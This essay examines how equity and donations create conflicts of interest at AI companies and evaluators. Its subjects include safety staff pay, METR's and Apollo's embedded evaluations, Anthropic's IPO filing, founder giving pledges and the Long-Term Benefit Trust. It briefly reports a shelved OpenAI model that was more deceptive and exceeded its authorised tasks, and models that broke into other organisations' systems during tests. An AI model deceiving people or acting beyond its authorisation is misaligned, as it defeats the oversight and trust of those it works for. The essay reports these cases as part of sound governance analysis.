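Scholl's argument is strongest for a ban on equity for everyone, because the founders have more influence over releases than any evaluator and far more money at stake. The objection about expense is also strongest for such a ban. Paying each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees an extra $1.5 million a year in cash would cost about $8 billion, or 12% of its revenue. A company that did this alone might also lose staff to rivals that still offered shares.

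Carlsmith's reasons for taking equity are weak reasons to prefer it to cash of equal value. Safety researchers could give the cash to charity, support their families with it or live on it after resigning. Cash would also give them more freedom than unvested shares, which they lose if they leave. They would no longer profit from a rise in the company's value, but they could invest elsewhere. Many funds hold AI stocks, so investing in them would still leave a conflict of interest, but a smaller one, because a researcher has much less influence over share prices across the industry than over the employer's share price.

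His concern about recruitment applies to lower pay. He believes that many strong AI researchers care about both safety and money, and that some of them would work on making models more capable if safety jobs paid much less. The people who still took the safety jobs might be more devoted to the mission, but devotion can also bias judgment.

Under a voluntary policy, researchers who refuse shares would give up millions of dollars to solve a problem their employer created. The volunteers would probably be the people whom money influences least, so the policy would remove shares where they do the least harm. A few refusals could still be useful in a crisis, when the public might want to hear from an insider with nothing to gain. The Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity had considered giving up all of it for this reason. They added that doing so would barely change their charitable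 reasons for wanting Anthropic to succeed, because their colleagues' shares would fund many of the same causes.

Most of the arguments for letting safety staff keep shares are therefore arguments against making them poorer. Paying them the same value in cash would avoid that, and the largest companies can afford it. The main drawback is that the executives who receive the safety staff's advice would still hold much larger stakes.

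### Which safety tasks are most exposed?

Owning shares creates a larger conflict of interest in some kinds of safety work than in others. Suppose a researcher owns $10 million in shares and can delay a release by three months, which would lower the share price by 5%. Delaying it would cost her $500,000. The conflict is direct, but other people can see her decision and ask her to explain it.

Now suppose that she only estimates the risk for a published report. If she writes 3% instead of 1%, she raises the chance of the same delay by ten percentage points, which costs her $50,000 on average. She has less money at stake, but her estimate could be more biased because nobody knows the right answer, and in the experiments wishful thinking was greater when the evidence was ambiguous. A biased estimate can also mislead an executive who would have made the right decision with a better one.

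Some safety research also improves the product. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce danger and please customers. Shares give a researcher a reason to do this work, and she has little to gain from misreporting the results if customers will soon find out whether the method works. The conflict of interest arises earlier, when she chooses between this project and one that might reveal a reason not to release the model. Carlsmith's job involves both kinds of work, because Claude's character affects how much customers like it, but an evaluation of that character could also suggest that further training is unsafe.

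A company could therefore start with a few people, offering cash instead of shares to those who recommend for or against a release and those who write its risk estimates.

### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

A company can also bring in evaluators who own no shares in it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the publication of their conclusions.

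Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic thus accepts this principle for outside evaluators, and Scholl wanted it to apply the same principle to its own risk evaluators.

The new terms are better for METR in one respect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report Anthropic issued in August, and Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR reviewers had relied only on the company's own report. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on much greater access. Anthropic redacted most of the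 evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and tell readers about the redactions.

Greater access gave METR more evidence, but readers cannot check much of it. They have to rely more on METR's judgment, so its own conflicts of interest matter more.

In mid-November, OpenAI reached similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, and announced the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing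 a model just before release is too late, because incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face can happen much earlier in development.

The evaluator METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free tokens from them to run their models. It promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Its staff get no shares from the companies they assess, but its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies. METR can afford this for now because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. It is therefore a working example of paying risk evaluators in cash, though its staff forgo the equity that makes up most of the pay at an AI company.

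Apollo Research asks the companies it tests to pay a fair market rate, as in more established industries. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the outcome, and any other grants or investments from those companies. Apollo keeps staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. These rules remove the more obvious conflicts, but a company that dislikes a result can hire a different evaluator next time, so an evaluator can have a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

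Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture creates a closer financial tie. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing Anthropic's business, but the loss might be much more serious for the managers of its evaluation unit.

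### Dependence without shares

An evaluator with no equity and no fee still needs the company's permission to do the work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its government examiners. METR could embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it had lost access, but this threat works only while the public is paying attention.

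Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. But few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them learned at the companies. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

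Evaluators sometimes leave to work for AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic could gain millions of dollars in shares by doing so, and may not want to offend a future employer. The hope of a job can therefore have some of the same effect as an unvested share grant, but a rule against owning shares would not cover it.

METR has published findings that the companies it assessed might not have welcomed. Its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, later helped test OpenAI's, and found new vulnerabilities in both. This is some evidence that METR's dependence on access hasn't silenced it. But a company can fix such flaws without delaying a product, and may be glad to learn of them. Publishing a finding that a finished model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

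In another project, companies gave METR access to their best internal models, and METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which confidential information could appear in the public version, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Gifts from people who own AI shares

Many AI safety charities depend on a few donors, some of whom own or have owned shares in AI companies. Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith's former employer, gave more than $205 million for work on advanced AI in roughly two years from January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient. Much of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic and later moved much of that stake into a nonprofit. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, received about $26 million from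 Coefficient in 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million in October, according to its *Funders* page.

METR has a stricter rule than most and does not accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. METR's summary of the rule doesn't mention investors. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It has also received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

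Gifts from employees could soon be much larger than Coefficient's. The Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity said that the company adds $3 for every $1 of shares that early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. Later employees get a smaller match. If the match covers the full current value, an early employee with $100 million in shares could direct $200 million to charity by donating half of them. That is about as much as Coefficient gave to AI work in those two years, and by one estimate 600 early employees own at least $100 million each. Much of the money may go to other causes, such as global health. (The founders have made larger but non-binding pledges.)

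A charity that expects such gifts has an indirect stake in the share price. If a pause by every company lowered the price by 9%, the $200 million would shrink by $18 million. The charity might then hesitate to campaign for a pause, or to criticise the company whose staff donate to it. Drug trials tend to favour the companies that pay for them, which gives some reason to worry, but nobody has measured a similar effect among AI safety charities.

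Donors can also influence which subjects researchers study. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one way of studying the inner workings of models "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Other researchers worry that a close-knit community that already expects AI to be dangerous may read too much into signs that models are misbehaving. A charity could therefore exaggerate the danger from AI in general while going easy on the company whose shares pay its staff.

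## Do the decisions of AI companies follow the money?

If the shares that founders and staff own drive the race to build stronger models, we would expect AI companies to keep building when safety conflicts with growth, and to slow down only when it costs them little. Only some of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 fits this prediction.

### OpenAI's revenue memo

On December 3, 2026, Greg Brockman sent OpenAI's staff a memo that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's "north star", replacing weekly users as its most important metric, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). This measure adds up OpenAI's expected future revenue, but counts money less the later it arrives. With a discount rate of 10%, for example, $110 million next year counts the same as $100 million today. Brockman asked staff to consider a project's effect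 on revenue before starting it, and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. He explained that OpenAI would face more scrutiny as a public company, which it expects to become in 2027.

The memo also links revenue to stronger models. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI expects its revenue over the next two years to be based mainly on its most advanced reasoning models, and Brockman promised to keep investing in them. He told staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but "resist those which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*).

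Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion in May, so he has a strong personal reason to want a successful IPO. But he might well have sent the same memo if he owned no shares, because OpenAI needs the revenue. Constantin reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, and that it is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below target.

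The six-month horizon could still affect safety. A project to understand how models deceive people might take three years and never earn anything, so it would do badly on the new measure. Brockman made an exception for long-term bets such as using AI to develop drugs. If OpenAI gives safety research the same exception, the memo may have little effect on how safe its models are.

### What Anthropic told investors

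Anthropic's S-1 has an unusually long risk section, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that it may become less able to measure whether the models behave as intended.

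Mowshowitz thinks the filing, though long, plays down the danger. He notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also thinks it understated how much it would pay for safety.

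In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges a conflict between growth and safety. Mills reports that the company said its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

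Anthropic is developing a technology that it considers dangerous and expects to be very profitable. This fits the claim that money drives its decisions, but the founders would have the same plan if they owned no equity and believed that a less careful rival would otherwise develop it first.

The warnings also don't prove that Anthropic puts safety before money. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talking about extinction has helped Anthropic commercially by marking it out as the careful company. In a prospectus, the same warnings become legal statements about what managers believe could go wrong. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a known risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include it even if the founders care only about the share price.

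An amendment to Anthropic's S-1 shows how hard it is to infer motives from these documents. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 10, eight days before it priced its shares, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this judgment on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction.

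Executives who wanted to hide bad news could have delayed this decision until after the IPO. But investors may have seen the decision as good news, since a company that doubles its pace of research might overtake its competitors.

### Decisions that cost money

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

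OpenAI held the model back during a quarter in which it was missing its revenue target, with an IPO ahead. That is evidence against the idea that it releases whatever will sell. The financial cost may have been modest, though, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the decision, since businesses don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that customers like but that safety staff think is dangerous to everyone else.

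Anthropic took a more expensive position in its dispute with the US Department of War by refusing to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department declared the company a security risk. Nolan reports that courts have since disagreed about the department's decision, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

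Anthropic's leaders presumably knew that refusing would lose them business and anger the government just as they were preparing to go public. The refusal may also have attracted customers and staff who admired it, and the share price more than doubled between April and May. But it would be hard to predict the refusal from the founders' shares alone. The refusal also concerned how people may use a model, so it is weaker evidence of whether the founders would stop building stronger ones.

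In summer 2026, both companies paused some training while they investigated models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The pauses didn't stop development. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28.

The companies' research shows a similar mixture. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, aimed to improve the use of human feedback in training, which can also make a chatbot more helpful to customers. Another 24% tried to work out what happens inside a model, which had less obvious commercial value. Only one paper presented simple demonstrations of AI deception, and none studied how to keep an untrustworthy model under control.

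Delaney and colleagues counted AI companies' papers and also considered the companies' incentives. They expected companies to have little reason to do more work on demonstrations of deception, dangers from AI systems interacting with each other, or models that are safe by design. The count leaves out unpublished research and ends in 2024, so the balance between topics may have changed. The findings suggest that money affects which dangers companies study, even when they do a lot of safety research.

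### Calls for a slowdown

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Nolan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included senior researchers, who often own a lot of stock. In the textbook model of share prices, a one-year pause by every company would cost someone with $10 million in shares about $900,000.

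The letter is good evidence that owning shares doesn't stop people from wanting the option to slow down. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown, because the signers asked for the tools to slow down, not for a pause. Comparing the signers' holdings with those of colleagues who didn't sign would be more informative than counting names, but nobody has published such a comparison.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while Anthropic was preparing its IPO. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps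 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

In the textbook model, a single 90-day delay by every company would lower a share's value by about 2.3%. At the December price, that would cost Amodei roughly $670 million. He proposed the delay anyway, which counts against the simple view that he says whatever raises the share price.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Rules for a whole industry can protect the companies that already lead it. If compliance costs $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue on compliance, while a competitor with $1 billion in revenue would spend 10%. To make up for one 90-day delay, the rules would only have to weaken competitors enough to raise Anthropic's expected profits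 by about 2.4%.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic will ever have to keep its promises. The company submitted a draft S-1 to the regulator on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). Within days, it said that it would support a pause if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The State of Brand, a marketing publication, argues that this pledge requires no sacrifice during the IPO, because rivals would have to slow down verifiably and Anthropic admits that developing a way to verify this could take more than a decade. Mowshowitz also concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't slow down alone, although it will accept embedded evaluators.

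A refusal to stop unilaterally doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere. Someone who cares only about the share price would refuse, but so would someone who fears that a less careful competitor would take the lead. The details of the proposed rules are better evidence. A leader who wanted protection from competitors would favour expensive licences and paperwork, which are hardest on small companies. The wait in Amodei's plan would apply first to whoever had the strongest model and could give competitors time to catch up, so it looks less like regulatory capture than the plan's testing requirements do.

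Future behaviour could provide better evidence. If Anthropic is sincere, it should support exemptions for smaller companies that pose little danger, and keep supporting the same rules whether it is ahead or behind. Once Congress is considering a specific bill, Anthropic's lobbyists should not quietly try to weaken the parts that cost the company most. Waiting 60 days on its own before using a much stronger model for research would be strong evidence of sincerity, because competitors would not have to wait.

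### Other reasons to keep building

Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, the Anthropic safety researcher who supported Jacob Coxon's warning after he resigned, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Researchers may also enjoy the work or the status it brings. These explanations lead to different predictions about people who have no financial stake or whose stake has changed.

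| Reason to keep building | People with no equity | People who have cashed out | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal equity | More willing to slow down than colleagues with shares | More willing to slow down after selling | More willing once they have no shares left |
| Belief that their own company is safer | As keen as colleagues to stay ahead | No change | Leave when they lose trust, perhaps for a company they trust more |
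| Competition | Unwilling to stop alone, but open to rules for everyone | No change | Still want rules for everyone |
| Status | Keen if their job is important | Stay in the job even though they are rich | Look for another prominent role |
| Curiosity | As keen as colleagues, even in universities | Keep doing research | Go where they can study the best models |
| Investor pressure | Under the same pressure at work | No change while they stay | Freer to support a slowdown |

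Altman has kept building OpenAI without owning shares in it, which suggests that equity isn't necessary, though his investments in OpenAI's suppliers make him an imperfect test. Anthropic's founders each sold about $280 million of stock and stayed, but they still own so much that the sales are little evidence of what they would do without a stake. People who sold almost all their stock and kept working at an AI company would be the most useful to study.

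The careers of people who have left fit the second row of the table fairly well, since Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever started his own AI company. The trust in themselves that Coxon saw among Anthropic's staff could be sincere but misplaced. If the staff of three competing companies each think their own is the safest, at least two are mistaken. Owning shares may contribute to the mistake, but so may loyalty and people's tendency to join companies they already trust.

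Some researchers also believe they need stronger models to make later ones safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument in September 2026. According to Nolan, he also warned that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky, and supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. These views fit the competition row, since the rules he wants would restrain OpenAI's rivals too.

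Comparing companies helps to separate the effect of competition from that of personal wealth. A pause in AI development would threaten a smaller share of the wealth of Mark Zuckerberg or Google's founders than of an Anthropic founder. If founders' stakes in AI were the main reason for the race, Meta and Google should be noticeably less eager to compete, but Meta offered researchers pay packages of $100 million to catch up. This supports competition as an explanation, although both companies may also fear that a rival's AI will take their advertising customers.

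Investor pressure could influence a company's decisions even if no employee owned shares, because a company that needs money has to satisfy the people who provide it. OpenAI is in this position now. Anthropic has far more cash, and its founders control just over half the votes on most shareholder decisions, so investors have less power over it. Yet Anthropic has kept releasing stronger models, so investor pressure can't be the only reason companies do this. However, its huge commitments to pay for computing limit how far it could slow down.

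### Comparing what staff and outsiders believe

The well-known surveys of AI researchers can't show whether people with larger equity stakes think AI is less dangerous, because they didn't record how much equity respondents owned. One of them is a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, as Nolan reports.

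Some of Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and Evan Hubinger, give higher estimates than that, and Marks says that concern rises with seniority. Senior staff also tend to own more stock, so if shares simply made people optimistic, we would expect concern to fall with seniority. But Delaney and colleagues note that concern about AI's dangers was an important reason for founding all three of the leading companies they studied. The founders might give even higher estimates if they owned no shares.

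Selection could also create a difference in the other direction. Suppose 500 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and another 500 put it at 20%. AI companies hire 200 from the first group but only 50 from the second, because worried people are less likely to apply. The average estimate is then 5.6% among staff and 12.8% among everyone else. If 20 of the optimists and 25 of the worried staff later resign, the average is 12% among former staff and 4.2% among those who remain. A survey would show that current staff were much less worried than academics or former staff, even though nobody had changed their mind and shares had no effect.

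Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the same people for risk estimates before and after they receive or sell shares. They could also compare people who joined Anthropic shortly before and shortly after its share price more than doubled in spring 2026. If each person received $2 million in stock at the price investors were then paying, those who joined earlier would have more than twice as many shares. People hired a few weeks apart should otherwise be fairly similar, so a consistent difference in their confidential risk estimates would be evidence that the size of their stake affected those estimates.

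### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

A company can take risks that most of its employees would reject. Suppose that racing ahead carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and slowing down carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy. Shareholders would lose their whole investment in a catastrophe or a bankruptcy, so a company that considered only money would race. The employees would probably prefer to slow down, because they could find other jobs after a bankruptcy.

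A company can ignore this preference without anyone planning it. Managers may hire people who seem to fit in, without asking about their views on risk, and worried employees may leave because they feel sidelined. Work is also divided among many teams. If five teams each approve a step that adds a 1% risk, each team may think its own step is acceptable, although together they have approved a risk of almost 5%. An employee who sees the total may still hesitate to object alone.

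Some employees have a better reason than money to stay, because they expect a successful company to use its wealth and influence for good, such as by funding safety research or persuading governments to regulate AI. They may therefore accept some extra danger to keep the company in business. That can be sensible if the company does use its power well, but if staff at competing companies all reason this way, together they speed up the race to build AI.

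Still, employees can change what a company does. Jain's safety standards stopped a planned OpenAI release. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe how staff made Brockman retreat in a dispute involving a company statement on AI policy. But the good intentions of staff give outsiders much less protection when nobody at the company has the authority to stop a release or to add up the risks that separate teams have accepted.

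## Which changes to ownership and pay would weaken the conflict?

A completely selfish person who sees the danger accurately will accept a risk of catastrophe of up to *g* / (*g* + *L*), where *g* is their gain from a safe release and *L* is their loss in a catastrophe. A company can therefore make its people more careful by reducing the gain or increasing the loss. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, only reducing the gain works, because nobody would be left to cancel a bonus, sue a founder or pay a fine.

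### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's 2019 profit cap limited the gain directly. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and later holders had lower limits. The table shows the effect on an employee with a $2 million grant capped at ten times that amount. The last two columns show what the employee would lose if a one-year pause by every company lowered OpenAI's value by 9%.

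| Growth in the company's value | Grant without a cap | Grant with the cap | Loss from a pause, no cap | Loss from a pause, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $10 million | $10 million | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 10 times | $20 million | $20 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| 20 times | $40 million | $20 million | $3.6 million | Nothing |

After twentyfold growth, a pause would cost the employee nothing. But a serious accident might not cost anything either, because the grant would keep its full value until the company had lost half of its own. (The price of the units also depended on how likely they were to reach the cap, so the real effect would have been less abrupt.)

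A cap this high still leaves a strong incentive. The selfish employee who has $1 million and values life at 10 units of utility would accept a 32% risk of extinction to gain $100 million if the release was safe. Capping the gain at $20 million lowers that risk to 23%. Lowering it to 5% would require a cap of about $700,000, less than half of OpenAI's average stock pay for a single year.

In a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not now that many strong companies were competing. OpenAI removed it that October. An employee whose $2 million grant grew fiftyfold would now keep all $100 million. Under the cap, $80 million of that would have gone to the nonprofit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company instead. The nonprofit probably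 does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI grows moderately, and worse if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is when the cap would have restrained staff most.

### A chief executive without shares

Altman went further than a cap by taking no direct equity. According to Stokel-Walker, he or someone he designates also decides whether each model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards.

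Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, but the company's record doesn't clearly show that it is more cautious than companies whose leaders own billions of dollars in shares. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic, whose founders are among the richest people in the industry, also paused some training in 2026. This doesn't settle whether owning no shares removes the conflict, because one chief executive is too few to measure an effect and Altman's investments in OpenAI's suppliers make him a poor test. Even a leader with no stake at all would still depend on advice from staff who own shares.

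### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders kept their shares, but each has pledged to give away 80% of them. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The founders could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO price.

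The Anthropic founders' donation pledges don't bind them. The company's S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Only gifts already made are final, such as the 4.6 million shares Amodei has put into donor-advised funds, about 2% of what he has pledged.

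If a founder with $28.9 billion keeps the promise to give away 80%, a 9% fall in the share price would cost the founder about $520 million instead of $2.6 billion. In the simple model, this doesn't make the founder more careful. The selfish founder who would have $14 billion by going ahead and $1.4 billion by stopping would accept up to a 12% risk of extinction. After giving away 80%, the founder would have $2.8 billion or $280 million, and would accept up to 13%. Going ahead still makes the founder ten times richer, which is worth as much as before, but staying alive is worth slightly less because there is less wealth to enjoy.

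A pledge to keep a fixed sum would work much better. If the founder kept $1 billion in either case and gave away the rest, going ahead would bring no personal financial gain.

A generous founder who has little use for another house might still want as much money as possible to give away, because the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first. If charities could save a life for $5,000, roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for its best programmes, a 9% fall in the share price would cost one founder's charities enough money to save about 416,000 lives.

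The same arithmetic favours caution once the founder counts the people a catastrophe would kill. A pause that reduced the chance of killing eight billion people by one in 19,000 would save just as many lives on average. A founder who sees the danger clearly therefore has very little charitable reason to take the risk. Planning to give the money away could still bias the founder's view of the danger, though nobody has measured whether it does. Someone who would be ashamed to risk lives for a yacht may find it easier to decide that a model is safe when the profits will buy malaria nets.

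Matching increases the sums at stake. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the company's giving programme, which matches early employees' gifts three to one. If an early employee donated half of her $10 million in shares, her charities would receive $20 million including the match. A 9% fall in the share price would then cost her $450,000 instead of $900,000, but it would cost the charities $1.8 million.

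The link to the share price ends when the donor-advised fund sells the shares and invests in something else. That may take a while, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), and the law doesn't require donor-advised funds to pay out any money each year. Anthropic could weaken the link by matching gifts in cash, or by asking the funds to sell matched shares as soon as they can.

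Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund strengthens the conflict because it gives employees who care about the fund's causes an unselfish reason to hope the share price rises. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the IPO price, which puts the first step at about $124.50 a share. The shares traded at $122.14 on December 3, so a rise of about 2% could let the board give the fund roughly $44 billion in stock.

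### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also gives some power to people who own none of its shares. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, whom Anthropic describes as "financially disinterested". According to Lichtenberg, the four current trustees are the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They gain nothing from a higher share price but would lose as much as anyone else in a catastrophe.

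The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders choose the other three through their Class F share (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors after notifying a board committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

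Reports differ on how much the trustees can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be right, because the trust could act through the directors it elects. Before the IPO, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But Frazier had seen no explicit rule that management must let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

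The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. Loops reports that Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have had the deciding vote in a dispute over a release.

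The founders and staff together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz. The staff presumably do this with their Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few matters. When the rules were harder to find, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, but that the details were unclear. Loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, then unpublished. Loops urged Anthropic to publish that agreement and another that might restrict how the trust votes.

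The people who can overrule the trust therefore have the conflict of interest. If its directors held back a model just before a lock-up ended, the founders and staff could lose billions of dollars. OpenAI's staff had no legal power over the board in 2023, but they helped force out most of the directors while a share sale was pending. An override also has a legitimate purpose, since trustees could make bad decisions or fall under an outsider's influence. Requiring founders and staff to agree makes it harder for either group to remove the trust for its own benefit.

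The trust should gain power once enough founders have left and the Class F share disappears. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governing a company but not like an AI safety body. None of the four trustees built a career in AI safety, so they would probably need independent experts to tell them when a model was dangerous.

At OpenAI, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Stokel-Walker reports that under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation's 26% stake was worth about $220 billion at the August valuation. A 9% fall in that value would cost the foundation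 about $20 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, so its design creates less conflict of interest.

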